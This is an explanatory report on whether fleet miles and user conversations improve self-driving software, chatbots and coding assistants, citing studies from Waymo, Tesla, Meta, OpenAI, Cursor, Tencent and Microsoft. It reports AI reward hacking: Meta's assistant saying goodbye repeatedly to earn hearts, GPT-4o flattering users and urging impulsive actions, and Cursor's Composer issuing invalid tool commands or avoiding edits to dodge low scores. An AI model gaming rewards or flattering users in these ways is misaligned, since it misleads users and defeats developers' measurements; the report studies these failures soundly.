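As the long-tail model implies, once a car handles nearly everything, an average mile provides little new information. Suppose a fleet drives 29 million miles a day. If the software makes a serious error every 10 miles, the fleet produces 2.9 million examples a day, far more than engineers can use. If it makes one every 100,000 miles, the fleet produces 290. Major collisions, at one per 5.3 million miles, would happen five or six times a day. A fleet that drove only as many miles in total as the cars in Waymo's study would have about one.

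The best argument for a very large fleet is that it can find mistakes too rare for a small fleet to find. Early on, the software gets something wrong on every trip, so a few hundred test cars find enough mistakes. A million customers' cars become valuable later, when the remaining mistakes are rare.

But developers have to find those few examples among millions of miles of ordinary driving, and sending all the video to the company would be impractical. They therefore use triggers, which are rules in the car's software that save a short recording when something unusual happens. A trigger may respond when the owner brakes hard or takes the wheel, or when a new version of the software, running in the background without controlling the car, chooses a different action from the driver. Once engineers discover that the software handles a specific situation badly, such as a ladder lying in the road,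 they can send out a trigger that detects ladders and quickly collect many examples. They train the software on some of these and keep the rest to test the next version.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in July 2026 that the company trains its software on rare cases from its customers' driving, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*. He gave a total of 12 billion miles but didn't say how many recordings the company used or how much they improved the software, so outsiders can't tell how much this feedback loop contributes.

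Triggers also miss errors. If a car fails to see a cyclist but passes safely by luck, nobody brakes, so there may be nothing to trigger a recording. Some recordings are false alarms, because owners often take over when the car is merely slow or in the wrong lane. Engineers can replay the moment in simulation to estimate what the car would have done otherwise, but the estimate is only as reliable as the simulated behaviour of everyone else on the road.

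Finding a rare case does not guarantee a fix, as Waymo's trouble with roadworks showed in 2026. After its cars drove into freeway construction zones in May, the company paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company again paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo told Sataua that nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided.

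Waymo already had plenty of examples by then, since the 2025 training data included construction zones and road closures. The company had also known about this failure for months. Cones and barriers can be arranged in so many ways that the software has to interpret each arrangement, and another hundred recordings may not train it to do that. More miles help a developer discover such a problem, but solving it may take a different design.

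### The driver separates two thresholds

FSD can attract users long before it is safe enough to drive alone, because the person at the wheel catches its mistakes. Engineers classify it as Level 2, which means the human is responsible for watching the road. Tesla points out that the level describes how the designers divide responsibility, not how capable the software is. The usefulness threshold for a Level 2 system is therefore modest, since owners only have to find supervising the car easier or more pleasant than driving it.

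Tesla passed that threshold some time ago, and use has since grown quickly. In North America, cars with the newest computer drove 37 million miles with FSD in the first quarter of 2024 and 704 million in the third quarter of 2025. Part of this nineteenfold rise came from more cars having that computer, and price changes or free trials could have contributed too. Quality also seems to have mattered. On non-highway roads, where supervision is most tiring, FSD's share of miles rose after a major software release at the end of 2024, and Tesla attributes the change to that release. Drivers probably notice when FSD improves, unlike the search engine users in the Bing experiment.

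The threshold for driverless use is much higher, and the supervised crash rate isn't enough to tell how far away it is. Suppose, for illustration, that owners catch 99 of every 100 errors that would otherwise cause a major collision. Without the owner, the software would then have one major collision per 53,000 miles instead of one per 5.3 million. That is about 12 times worse than Tesla's figure for the average American driver, while the supervised rate is eight times better. If owners catch only 90% of these errors, the software alone would be close to the human average.

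In the long-tail model with α equal to 2, failures fall with the square root of the miles. To make the software in this example 12 times safer, Tesla would need about 150 times the 10 billion miles it had in the spring. At 29 million miles a day, that would take almost 150 years. Real software generalises, and engineers select the most useful recordings, so improvement is probably much faster than the model predicts. But collecting ordinary miles at the same rate clearly wouldn't be enough, so most of the progress would have to come from using the data better.

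A developer that relies on a supervised fleet is also training and testing a slightly different product from the one it wants to build. Owners take over before the situation becomes dangerous, so the logs contain few examples of the software recovering from its own serious mistakes. Once the driver is gone, engineers can no longer use takeovers to find those mistakes and have to rely on hard braking, near misses and requests for remote help.

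### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Even if a car has passed the threshold for driverless use, its developer may be unable to prove it. Human drivers have so few fatal crashes per mile that a test fleet could drive for years before the developer learned whether its cars were better or worse. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, calculates how many miles such a test would take.

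Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, a developer needs to drive far enough that a fleet with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so n is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The cars would need to drive considerably farther if a single death occurred, or to support a more ambitious claim. The table gives results from the same method for several cases. The last row is Kalra and Paddock's estimate of the miles needed to measure a death rate close to the human one, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

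| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer injuries than human drivers, after no injuries | 3.9 million |
| Fewer deaths than human drivers, after no deaths | 275 million |
| The same, after one death | 435 million |
| The same, after two deaths | 580 million |
| A tenth as many deaths as human drivers, after no deaths | 2.75 billion |
| The death rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion |

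Waymo's evidence on injuries is therefore much stronger than its evidence on deaths. Its 270 million miles are dozens of times what the test for injuries requires, even allowing for the injuries that did occur. They fall just short of the 275 million needed for deaths, and that minimum applies only if nobody has died in a crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. The national death rate also includes fast rural roads, where Waymo hardly drives. Reimer told Sataua that driverless cars will need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Showing that they are ten times safer on deaths would take at least 2.75 billion miles.

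The safer a car is, the more miles it takes to prove its safety, because there are fewer crashes to count. New software makes this harder, because the total goes back to zero if every major release counts as a new car. If the developer keeps the old miles instead, it is assuming that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is part of what it needs to prove.

Tesla's customers drive 275 million miles in less than ten days while supervising the software. Data from those miles can show that supervised driving is safe, but not how the car would perform without supervision.

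Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if only its mileage were known. In practice, developers also have simulations, closed-track tests and knowledge of how the system works. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list describes later work by researchers who started with the confidence this evidence provides and estimated how much safe driving adds to it. The researchers also tried to allow for changes to the car. They found that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the conclusion depends heavily on the initial confidence.

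In 2016 Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in automated mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo instead started in a small area and expanded as the evidence came in, so most of the miles that now support its safety case come from trips with paying passengers. These trips provide evidence of safety as well as training data. Regulators can let a service grow before the statistics on deaths are complete, so the date of a wide release depends partly on how much uncertainty they will accept.

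### Forecasts that counted miles

In 2016, estimates of when self-driving cars would be ready for the public ranged from four to ten years, according to Inverse's *Google, Tesla Rack Up the Miles*, which predicted that the cars would arrive as soon as companies had gathered enough data. Whether those estimates were right depends on what "ready" means. People could hail a driverless car in one part of Arizona in 2020, and in about ten American cities in 2026. Tesla still did not sell a car that drove itself without supervision.

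Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, first suggested that six billion miles of data would be enough for safe unsupervised driving. He promised that Tesla would deliver it by the end of 2025. The company missed that deadline, although its fleet had passed six billion miles by then. In January 2026, Electrek reports, Musk raised the requirement to about 10 billion miles.

The fleet reached that figure in the spring, but Carscoops noted in May that customers' cars were still Level 2 systems that needed a driver's full attention. Musk's next target for the feature was the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest. In October Tesla was promising it for customers' cars in 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

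The forecasts were partly right, since Tesla put driverless taxis on the road that January, somewhat before the 10-billion-mile mark. But those taxis work in selected areas with help from remote operators, whereas Musk had promised a feature for customers' own cars.

A fleet's daily mileage is known, so it is easy to forecast when the fleet will reach 10 billion miles, but hard to forecast how good the software will be by then. Musk did not estimate how often the cars would fail without a driver at six or 10 billion miles, or how quickly that rate was falling. When six billion miles proved too few, he had given no reason to expect that 10 billion would be enough.

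## Do conversations with users make chatbots better?

Conversations with users help developers improve chatbots, mainly by showing what people ask for and where the chatbot goes wrong. Users' reactions are much less reliable for judging which answers are good. In the best-documented case, Meta made its chatbots more engaging over eight releases in eight months, but trained annotators supplied most of the judgements behind the improvements.

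### From a conversation to a better model

Unlike a search log, a chat log has no clicks to count, so developers need other ways to turn the text into training.

The simplest way to improve a chatbot using its conversations is to look for failures in them. Meta's engineers saw in live traffic that their chatbots often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. They collected examples of the mistake and trained on corrected versions. Over the next two releases, the share of replies in the right language rose from 62% to 86% for Hindi and from 58% to 98% for Spanish, as Nie, Guan and colleagues report in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026).

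Logged messages also serve as practice questions for reinforcement learning. The user contributes only the question. The model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second AI model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

Training prompts go out of date quickly. Each prompt includes the conversation so far, so an old one contains replies that the current model would no longer write. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the newest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a live test, people who used the copy trained on newer prompts chatted 10.6% more.

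Companies train the reward model by paying annotators to read conversations and pick the better of two possible replies. They can instead train it on what users did next, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, complaining or leaving.

Companies' terms limit which conversations they can use for training. In late 2025, OpenAI trained on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but by default it excluded business customers and developers using its API. Google offered a similar opt-out for personal Gemini accounts, and human reviewers read some of the chats. Anthropic generally did not train on customers' chats with Claude until that autumn, when it began asking personal users for permission while still excluding business customers. The companies could therefore use casual conversations more freely than professional work, where mistakes do more harm and good answers are more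 valuable.

### Meta's fifteen versions

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for entertainment and companionship. CharacterFlywheel is Meta's process for improving the model that powers these characters. Meta started from Llama 3.1 70B, one of its general-purpose models, and built seven versions before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight afterwards.

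For each of those eight, the team ran a week-long randomised test, typically sending 10% of traffic to the new version and another 10% to the current one. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a person used the product. Engagement depth is how much people used it, among those who used it at all, measured for example by the number of messages they sent. In the table, each dark block is a gain of about one percentage point, and each pale block is a loss of about one.

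| Version | Release | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 August 2024 | −0.38 | +3.52 ████ |
| 9 | 11 September | +1.73 ██ | +1.38 █ |
| 10 | 30 September | +2.09 ██ | +3.8 ████ |
| 11 | 25 October | +4.47 ████ | +18.2 ██████████████████ |
| 12 | 25 November | +0.05 | −2.9 ░░░ |
| 13 | 5 January 2025 | +2.12 ██ | +19.4 ███████████████████ |
| 14 | 14 February | +8.8 █████████ | +11.2 ███████████ |
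| 15 | 25 March | +0.41 | +5.0 █████ |

The paper's headline result, that seven of the eight versions had a positive lift, holds for breadth and depth separately. Only six versions improved both, because breadth fell in version 8 and depth fell in version 12. On each measure, five of the seven gains were statistically significant at the 95% level.

If the data loop were compounding, the lifts should grow. The average lift rose slightly between the first four releases and the last four, from 2.0% to 2.8% for breadth and from 6.7% to 8.2% for depth. But the time between releases also rose, from about three and a half weeks to five and a half. If each lift is relative to the previous version, depth grew by about 8% a month over the first four releases and 6% over the last four, and breadth by 2.5% and then 2.2%. These differences mean little when single releases range from −2.9% to +19.4%, so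 the lifts are best described as roughly steady.

Steady improvements do not show how strong the feedback loop was, because in the small model progress is steady both when the loop gain is below 1 and when research continues without a loop.

Having more users probably made little difference at this scale. Nie and colleagues had far more conversations than they could use, so they removed near-duplicates and cut the rest to a manageable sample. Another 1% of traffic would hardly have changed that sample, except by adding a few rare failures. The test of old and new prompts showed that having some fresh traffic mattered, but a company can have that without having the most users.

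Some of the gains had other causes. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone, as much as the version's whole gain. In version 10, the chatbot began offering pictures without being asked, which was the main reason for the 2.1% rise, according to the paper. In a separate test, changing the training algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%. New models also did not cause all of the growth in engagement over the period, according to the paper.

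### What the annotators contributed

The main training signal came from trained annotators, who compared replies, answered questions about their quality and rewrote bad ones. The annotators also had to keep supplying new judgements. A reward model trained on everything up to November 2024 matched annotators' choices in 62% of the comparisons in December's batch, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on December's batch as well, it matched 74%. For live conversations between annotators and the chatbot, the figure rose from 55% to 67%.

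More users produce more of these judgements only if the company also pays for more annotation. A growing product may bring in the money for that, but the growth then helps by adding funds, not data. A company with few users could buy similar judgements on conversations with its own testers.

Meta did that before the launch. The paper reports that the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, rose from 59.2% to 84.8% between versions 2 and 7, before the public had access. Over the next seven versions the score stayed between 81.1% and 86.7%. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7 and 5.8% in version 8. In the report's terms, seed data and paid work produced most of the improvement in these skills, and usage data added little that the benchmark could detect.

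Training a chatbot to be engaging also doesn't necessarily improve its other abilities. Version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, against 68.0% for the general model it came from. After launch, the chatbot got better at mathematics but worse at programming, with scores on the MBPP benchmark falling from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14. This may not matter to users who want companionship, but it means a forecaster can't treat a 19.4% rise in chatting as a sign that the underlying AI became more capable.

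### Why version 12 failed

The team had reason to expect version 12 to succeed, because its reward model rated the new version's replies above the old version's on 70.7% of prompts from public users, the highest rate of any version. After the release, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth did not change.

A reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it learned from. Training pushes the chatbot towards the replies that score highest, and enough training leads it to replies that the reward model overrates. One warning sign was that, on prompts from Meta's internal testers, the reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor only 43.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that the chatbot had adapted too closely to the sample of public conversations used to train the reward model.

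Nie and colleagues now recommend keeping the win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but they also report a win rate of 68.1% on public prompts for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. A difference between results on the two sets of prompts seems a better warning than a high win rate alone, though one failure is little evidence for a rule.

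Training on conversation logs can also reinforce a chatbot's bad habits. In one experiment, researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the prompts contained the chatbot's earlier replies, emojis included, and the chatbot imitated them. Recommendation systems trained on their own logs have a related problem.

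### Hearts, thumbs and flattery

Training directly on users' reactions would remove the need for annotators. Meta tried this on its general assistant, Meta AI, where users can put a heart on a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten earlier updates of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

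The team then trained three versions of the assistant. All three learned from reward models for helpfulness and safety, and two also learned from the heart model, with a weight of 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
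| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant learned to say goodbye, and the most heavily trained version sometimes did so turn after turn when the user had given no sign of leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

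Users also give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so the 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues found that their heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, as one would expect if people give hearts for warmth.

The CharacterFlywheel team had similar problems with thumbs-up data. Users tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question and press it when the final answer arrived, so a model trained on thumbs favored long answers over clarifying questions. Partly because of version 12, the team used such signals only to help choose among candidate replies for the training set, not as a direct reward.

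OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward when training an update to GPT-4o, which reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery to an update that combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company believes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not publish a test that isolated the effect of this data, so how much it contributed is uncertain.

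OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem too, and none of them checked for flattery. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

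This is a more serious failure than the goodbyes, because the live test results matched the faulty signal. When Meta's version 12 went wrong, engagement fell and the engineers noticed. With flattery, as with recommenders trained on clicks, usage can rise while quality falls.

Wide release did help OpenAI notice the problem. Within two days, early usage and feedback from the public had convinced it that something was wrong, which its small test had not. OpenAI also learned that many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had not focused on before.

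### Learning from the next message

People who dislike an answer often say why. They may ask for a shorter version, point out a mistake or rephrase their request. Such messages contain much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and several research groups have tried to train chatbots on them. Most use WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who got free access in return for sharing their logs with researchers.

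Even the amount of feedback in these logs is uncertain. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified 26.5% of all user messages as new attempts with feedback, or about 36% if opening messages, which can't contain feedback, are excluded. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found criticism in only 17% of follow-up messages from the same collection and praise in 1%. Both teams used AI models to classify the messages, but their categories differed.

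Peng and colleagues extracted 186,000 usable reactions and trained a reward model on them. It matched or beat much larger reward models trained on paid comparisons on several benchmarks, but was behind on others. It improved with more data, and also when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people. The second result is some of the best evidence that a broad user base has value in itself. However, these results measure how well the reward model judges answers, not how much it improves a chatbot.

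A few bad examples can make a reward model much less accurate. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even if it is right to refuse. The team found and corrected 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without that correction, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on follow-up messages without sorting them first. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, the chatbot answers with a sentence, and the person complains. The method shows the model the complaint and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. For each word, the training signal is

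log p(word | conversation, follow-up) − log p(word | conversation)

where p is the probability the model gives to the word after the words before it. The signal is negative for the unwanted sentence, so training makes those words less likely next time. If the next message is about something else, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 conversations that others had selected for containing feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 randomly chosen conversations.

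| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains from selected conversations are small but consistent, and most shrink or vanish when the conversations are chosen at random. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 points on mathematics and coding. The selected conversations make up about 3% of WildChat, so training on most of a company's logs would presumably give results closer to those in the last column.

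The method learned one user's taste much faster. With a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. But this doesn't show that the model got better for other users.

Other results are less encouraging. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, either using the criticism or from scratch, and trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the rewrites. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, Vicuna scored 6.86 when the rewrites used the criticism and 6.38 when they did not. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, Vicuna scored 23.4 with the criticism and 28.0 without it, and Mistral scored 31.8 with it and 51.7 without it.

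Some of the praise was also misleading, because people often thanked the chatbot for going along with a request it should have refused. The largest gains in the study came from training that didn't use feedback. Mistral's WildBench score rose from −19 to 56 after training on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen WildChat prompts.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback looks useless partly because AI models judge the results. They had a large and a small model revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's comment. The comment raised the share of faults fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But when only the revision made with the comment fixed the fault, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large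 model and 54% for the small one.

This objection has some force against Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark scores came from GPT-4. However, the evidence for the objection also depends on an AI judge, which decided whether each fault was fixed. On real conversations, the judge agreed only weakly with a human (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions of single answers and did not train a model. Their results therefore show that the comments contain useful information, but not that a model can retain it.

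Users sometimes don't know whether an answer was right. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models do 30 tasks a day for simulated users and train each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one set of customer-service tasks, the customers could not see whether the model had made the change they wanted. A separate model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it approved were failures that the customer had said thank you for.

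The shopping tasks were easier because the simulated user knew the outcome, but the model still collapsed in three of five runs after its judge misclassified polite resignation as approval. Across 97 two-week runs, models trained on a larger share of failures tended to perform worse at the end (a correlation of −0.81). These were tiny models and simulated users, and a large company would filter its data more carefully and test a model before releasing it. But better filtering cannot recover information that the user never had. Chatbots that give medical, legal or technical advice have the same problem whenever the user can't check the answer.

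### Do companies with more users have better models?

Benchmark results from mid-2024 suggest that conversations with users were not the main source of progress. ChatGPT had many times as many users as Claude, and Anthropic generally did not train on its customers' chats. Yet in the results that Nie and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on six of eight tests, tied on one and scored lower only on a set of mathematics problems. Llama 3 405B, from Meta, whose assistant was newer than ChatGPT, beat GPT-4o on four of the eight.

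The 2024 comparison is more informative than a later one would be, because Anthropic has since begun training on personal users' chats. It shows that a company could build a leading chatbot without having the most conversations. Conversations may still be useful, since OpenAI might have done worse without them.

Too much else differs between the companies to measure the effect this way, including their computing power, their researchers and their budgets for annotators and purchased data. People also move to better models, so cause and effect run in both directions. User numbers depend on much besides quality, too. ChatGPT was early and became famous, while Meta could show its assistant to people who had opened Instagram for another reason.

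The benchmarks may also not measure what conversations improve. They consist largely of questions with checkable answers, such as exam questions and short programs, whereas the studies of chat feedback found many of the gains in tone, format and instruction-following. Coding products may be different, because a program's failure to run is clearer feedback than a user's polite reply.

Companies also learn from each other's chatbots. The WildChat logs come from ChatGPT, and researchers at Meta, Tsinghua University and ETH Zurich have used them to train other models. When Mistral improved so much by imitating GPT-4o-mini, it gained from whatever OpenAI had learned from its own users. A weak link between a company's user numbers and its chatbot's quality therefore doesn't show how much the whole field gains from use.

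A company could test whether conversations with users improve a chatbot by training two copies of a model with the same computing power and annotation budget, one on prompts and reactions from the public and the other only on its own testers' conversations. None of these studies makes that comparison. The closest is Meta's test of fresh and old prompts, but both sets came from earlier use.

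## Do coding assistants learn more from use than chatbots do?

Coding assistants get clearer feedback from their users than chatbots do. Companies have used this feedback to make suggestions more welcome and, in at least one careful comparison, to help an agent solve more problems. There is little evidence so far that it has given models new abilities. New abilities seem to come mostly from training tasks that developers build themselves, and even Cursor, which has plenty of usage data, has been making many more of these tasks.

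### What a programmer's actions reveal

Few chatbot users say whether an answer was good, but programmers can hardly avoid giving feedback on a coding assistant's suggestions. When the assistant proposes a line of code, the programmer either presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. Further feedback comes from whether the program runs, whether it passes its tests, and whether the code is still in the project a week later.

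Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, records such reactions on a large scale. Its Tab model, which predicts the programmer's next edit, was handling over 400 million requests a day by September 2025, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and has since renamed the product Grok Build, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026).

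The feedback is harder to interpret when the AI writes more than a few lines. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their work with coding agents, models that read and edit files and run commands by themselves. Only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project.

That share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 55.9% where person and agent shared the writing. The difference is probably due to less checking by people rather than better code, since an automatic security scan found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the mostly agent-written code as in the shared code. A company that rewarded its model for code that survives would be rewarding some of these flaws. In another quarter of the sessions, the person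 wrote all the committed code and used the agent for things like explanations and debugging, so there was no surviving agent code to count.

Programmers' messages to a coding agent are not much more informative than people's messages to a chatbot. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team classified the messages in 125,528 sessions between the company's engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Peng and colleagues found a similar mix in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Baumann and colleagues counted objections in 45.7% of turns, so the share of negative messages depends a lot on the users and the definition. What people do with the code gives coding assistants a clearer advantage.

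### From a keystroke to a new model

Cursor trains Tab directly on acceptances and rejections. Suppose it wants the model to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

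0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

This method needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each version before it can train the next. In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data. At the average rate, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time. A product with a tenth of the traffic would presumably need longer to collect a useful batch, so a large user base can make the cycle faster.

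The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would again accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Tab had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected. That makes the editor less distracting, but it doesn't show that the model writes better code, unless the accepted suggestions also became longer or more useful.

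*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Each round starts with billions of tokens of interactions with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it, all in about five hours. It reports that in a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%.

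These gains are small, and the company gives no margins of error. It also doesn't say how many rounds of training separated the two versions, so a forecaster can't work out the improvement per round. Faster replies might account for some of the drop in complaints.

Composer also learned to score well without helping users. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model could avoid a bad score by issuing one on a task it was likely to fail. Training reinforced this habit until Cursor started counting invalid commands as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the quality of edits, which made asking the user a question safer than attempting a risky change. The share of replies with edits fell until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

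Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't. That is probably true of an agent that keeps asking questions, but the argument is less convincing for security flaws, which a user may not discover for months.

### What Tencent and Microsoft found

Tencent's coding assistant learns from what programmers end up writing, whether or not they accept its suggestion. The editor requests suggestions as the programmer types, and for each request the system records the code before and after the cursor. It tracks the text between them until the programmer moves on, then treats that text as the right answer. Another AI model trims the text to a sensible length, and a checking step removes faulty code and passwords.

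*Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) reports that the acceptance rate for the assistant's suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months among programmers at Tencent Cloud. The share of all code that the AI wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the assistant wasn't merely making fewer suggestions. Among outside customers, the acceptance rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had evidently learned something more general than the habits of Tencent's staff.

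This gain came as the engineers got better at extracting, filtering and mixing examples, not from having more users, although the paper calls usage an "inexhaustible data engine". The main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples. The service had over 10,000 daily users who each triggered an average of 273 requests, so 50,000 is less than 2% of one day's requests.

In a separate test on Python code, quality was still rising as the number of examples increased from 30,000 to 200,000. The researchers measured quality by textual overlap with code from real use, which is a rough guide to whether code works. They limited the test because they lacked computing power for training, not because they had run out of data.

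Microsoft uses programmers' reactions less directly. Its engineers used simple rules to choose training examples from recorded editing sessions, but the model did not improve because the rules kept weak edits and discarded useful ones. For GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, they had another AI model grade each suggestion and ran automatic checks, such as whether the code still compiles. They used programmers' acceptances and dismissals to adjust the grader's instructions over 24 rounds (*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 2026).

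The same paper shows how much programmers' reactions to suggestions depend on the editor. When Microsoft tested its final model alone, dismissals rose by 12% compared with the previous system. When it also changed how the editor shows suggestions, dismissals fell by 10%. Neither estimate is precise, but in a third test, which left the model unchanged, hiding suggestions that the programmer had already ignored cut dismissals by 22%. A company that treats every dismissal as a judgement on the code would therefore sometimes train its model on misleading data.

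Live users were still useful as testers. Microsoft tried 24 candidate models on them, and none of its offline test scores reliably predicted the results. But each experiment needed only a small fraction of Copilot's users, usually for a week or two, so a company doesn't need the largest user base to test models this way.

Microsoft's results also give limited evidence about the demand response. With the new model and editor, the share of people who accepted suggestions on at least two days rose by 2.9%, plus or minus 2.5%. Chance could explain the rise, since this was one of 12 measures, and so could speed, since suggestions also appeared 11% faster. In a survey of 25 heavy users inside the company, 22 noticed no change in quality. The engineers mainly wanted to replace several models with one without making the product worse, so a large response would have been surprising.

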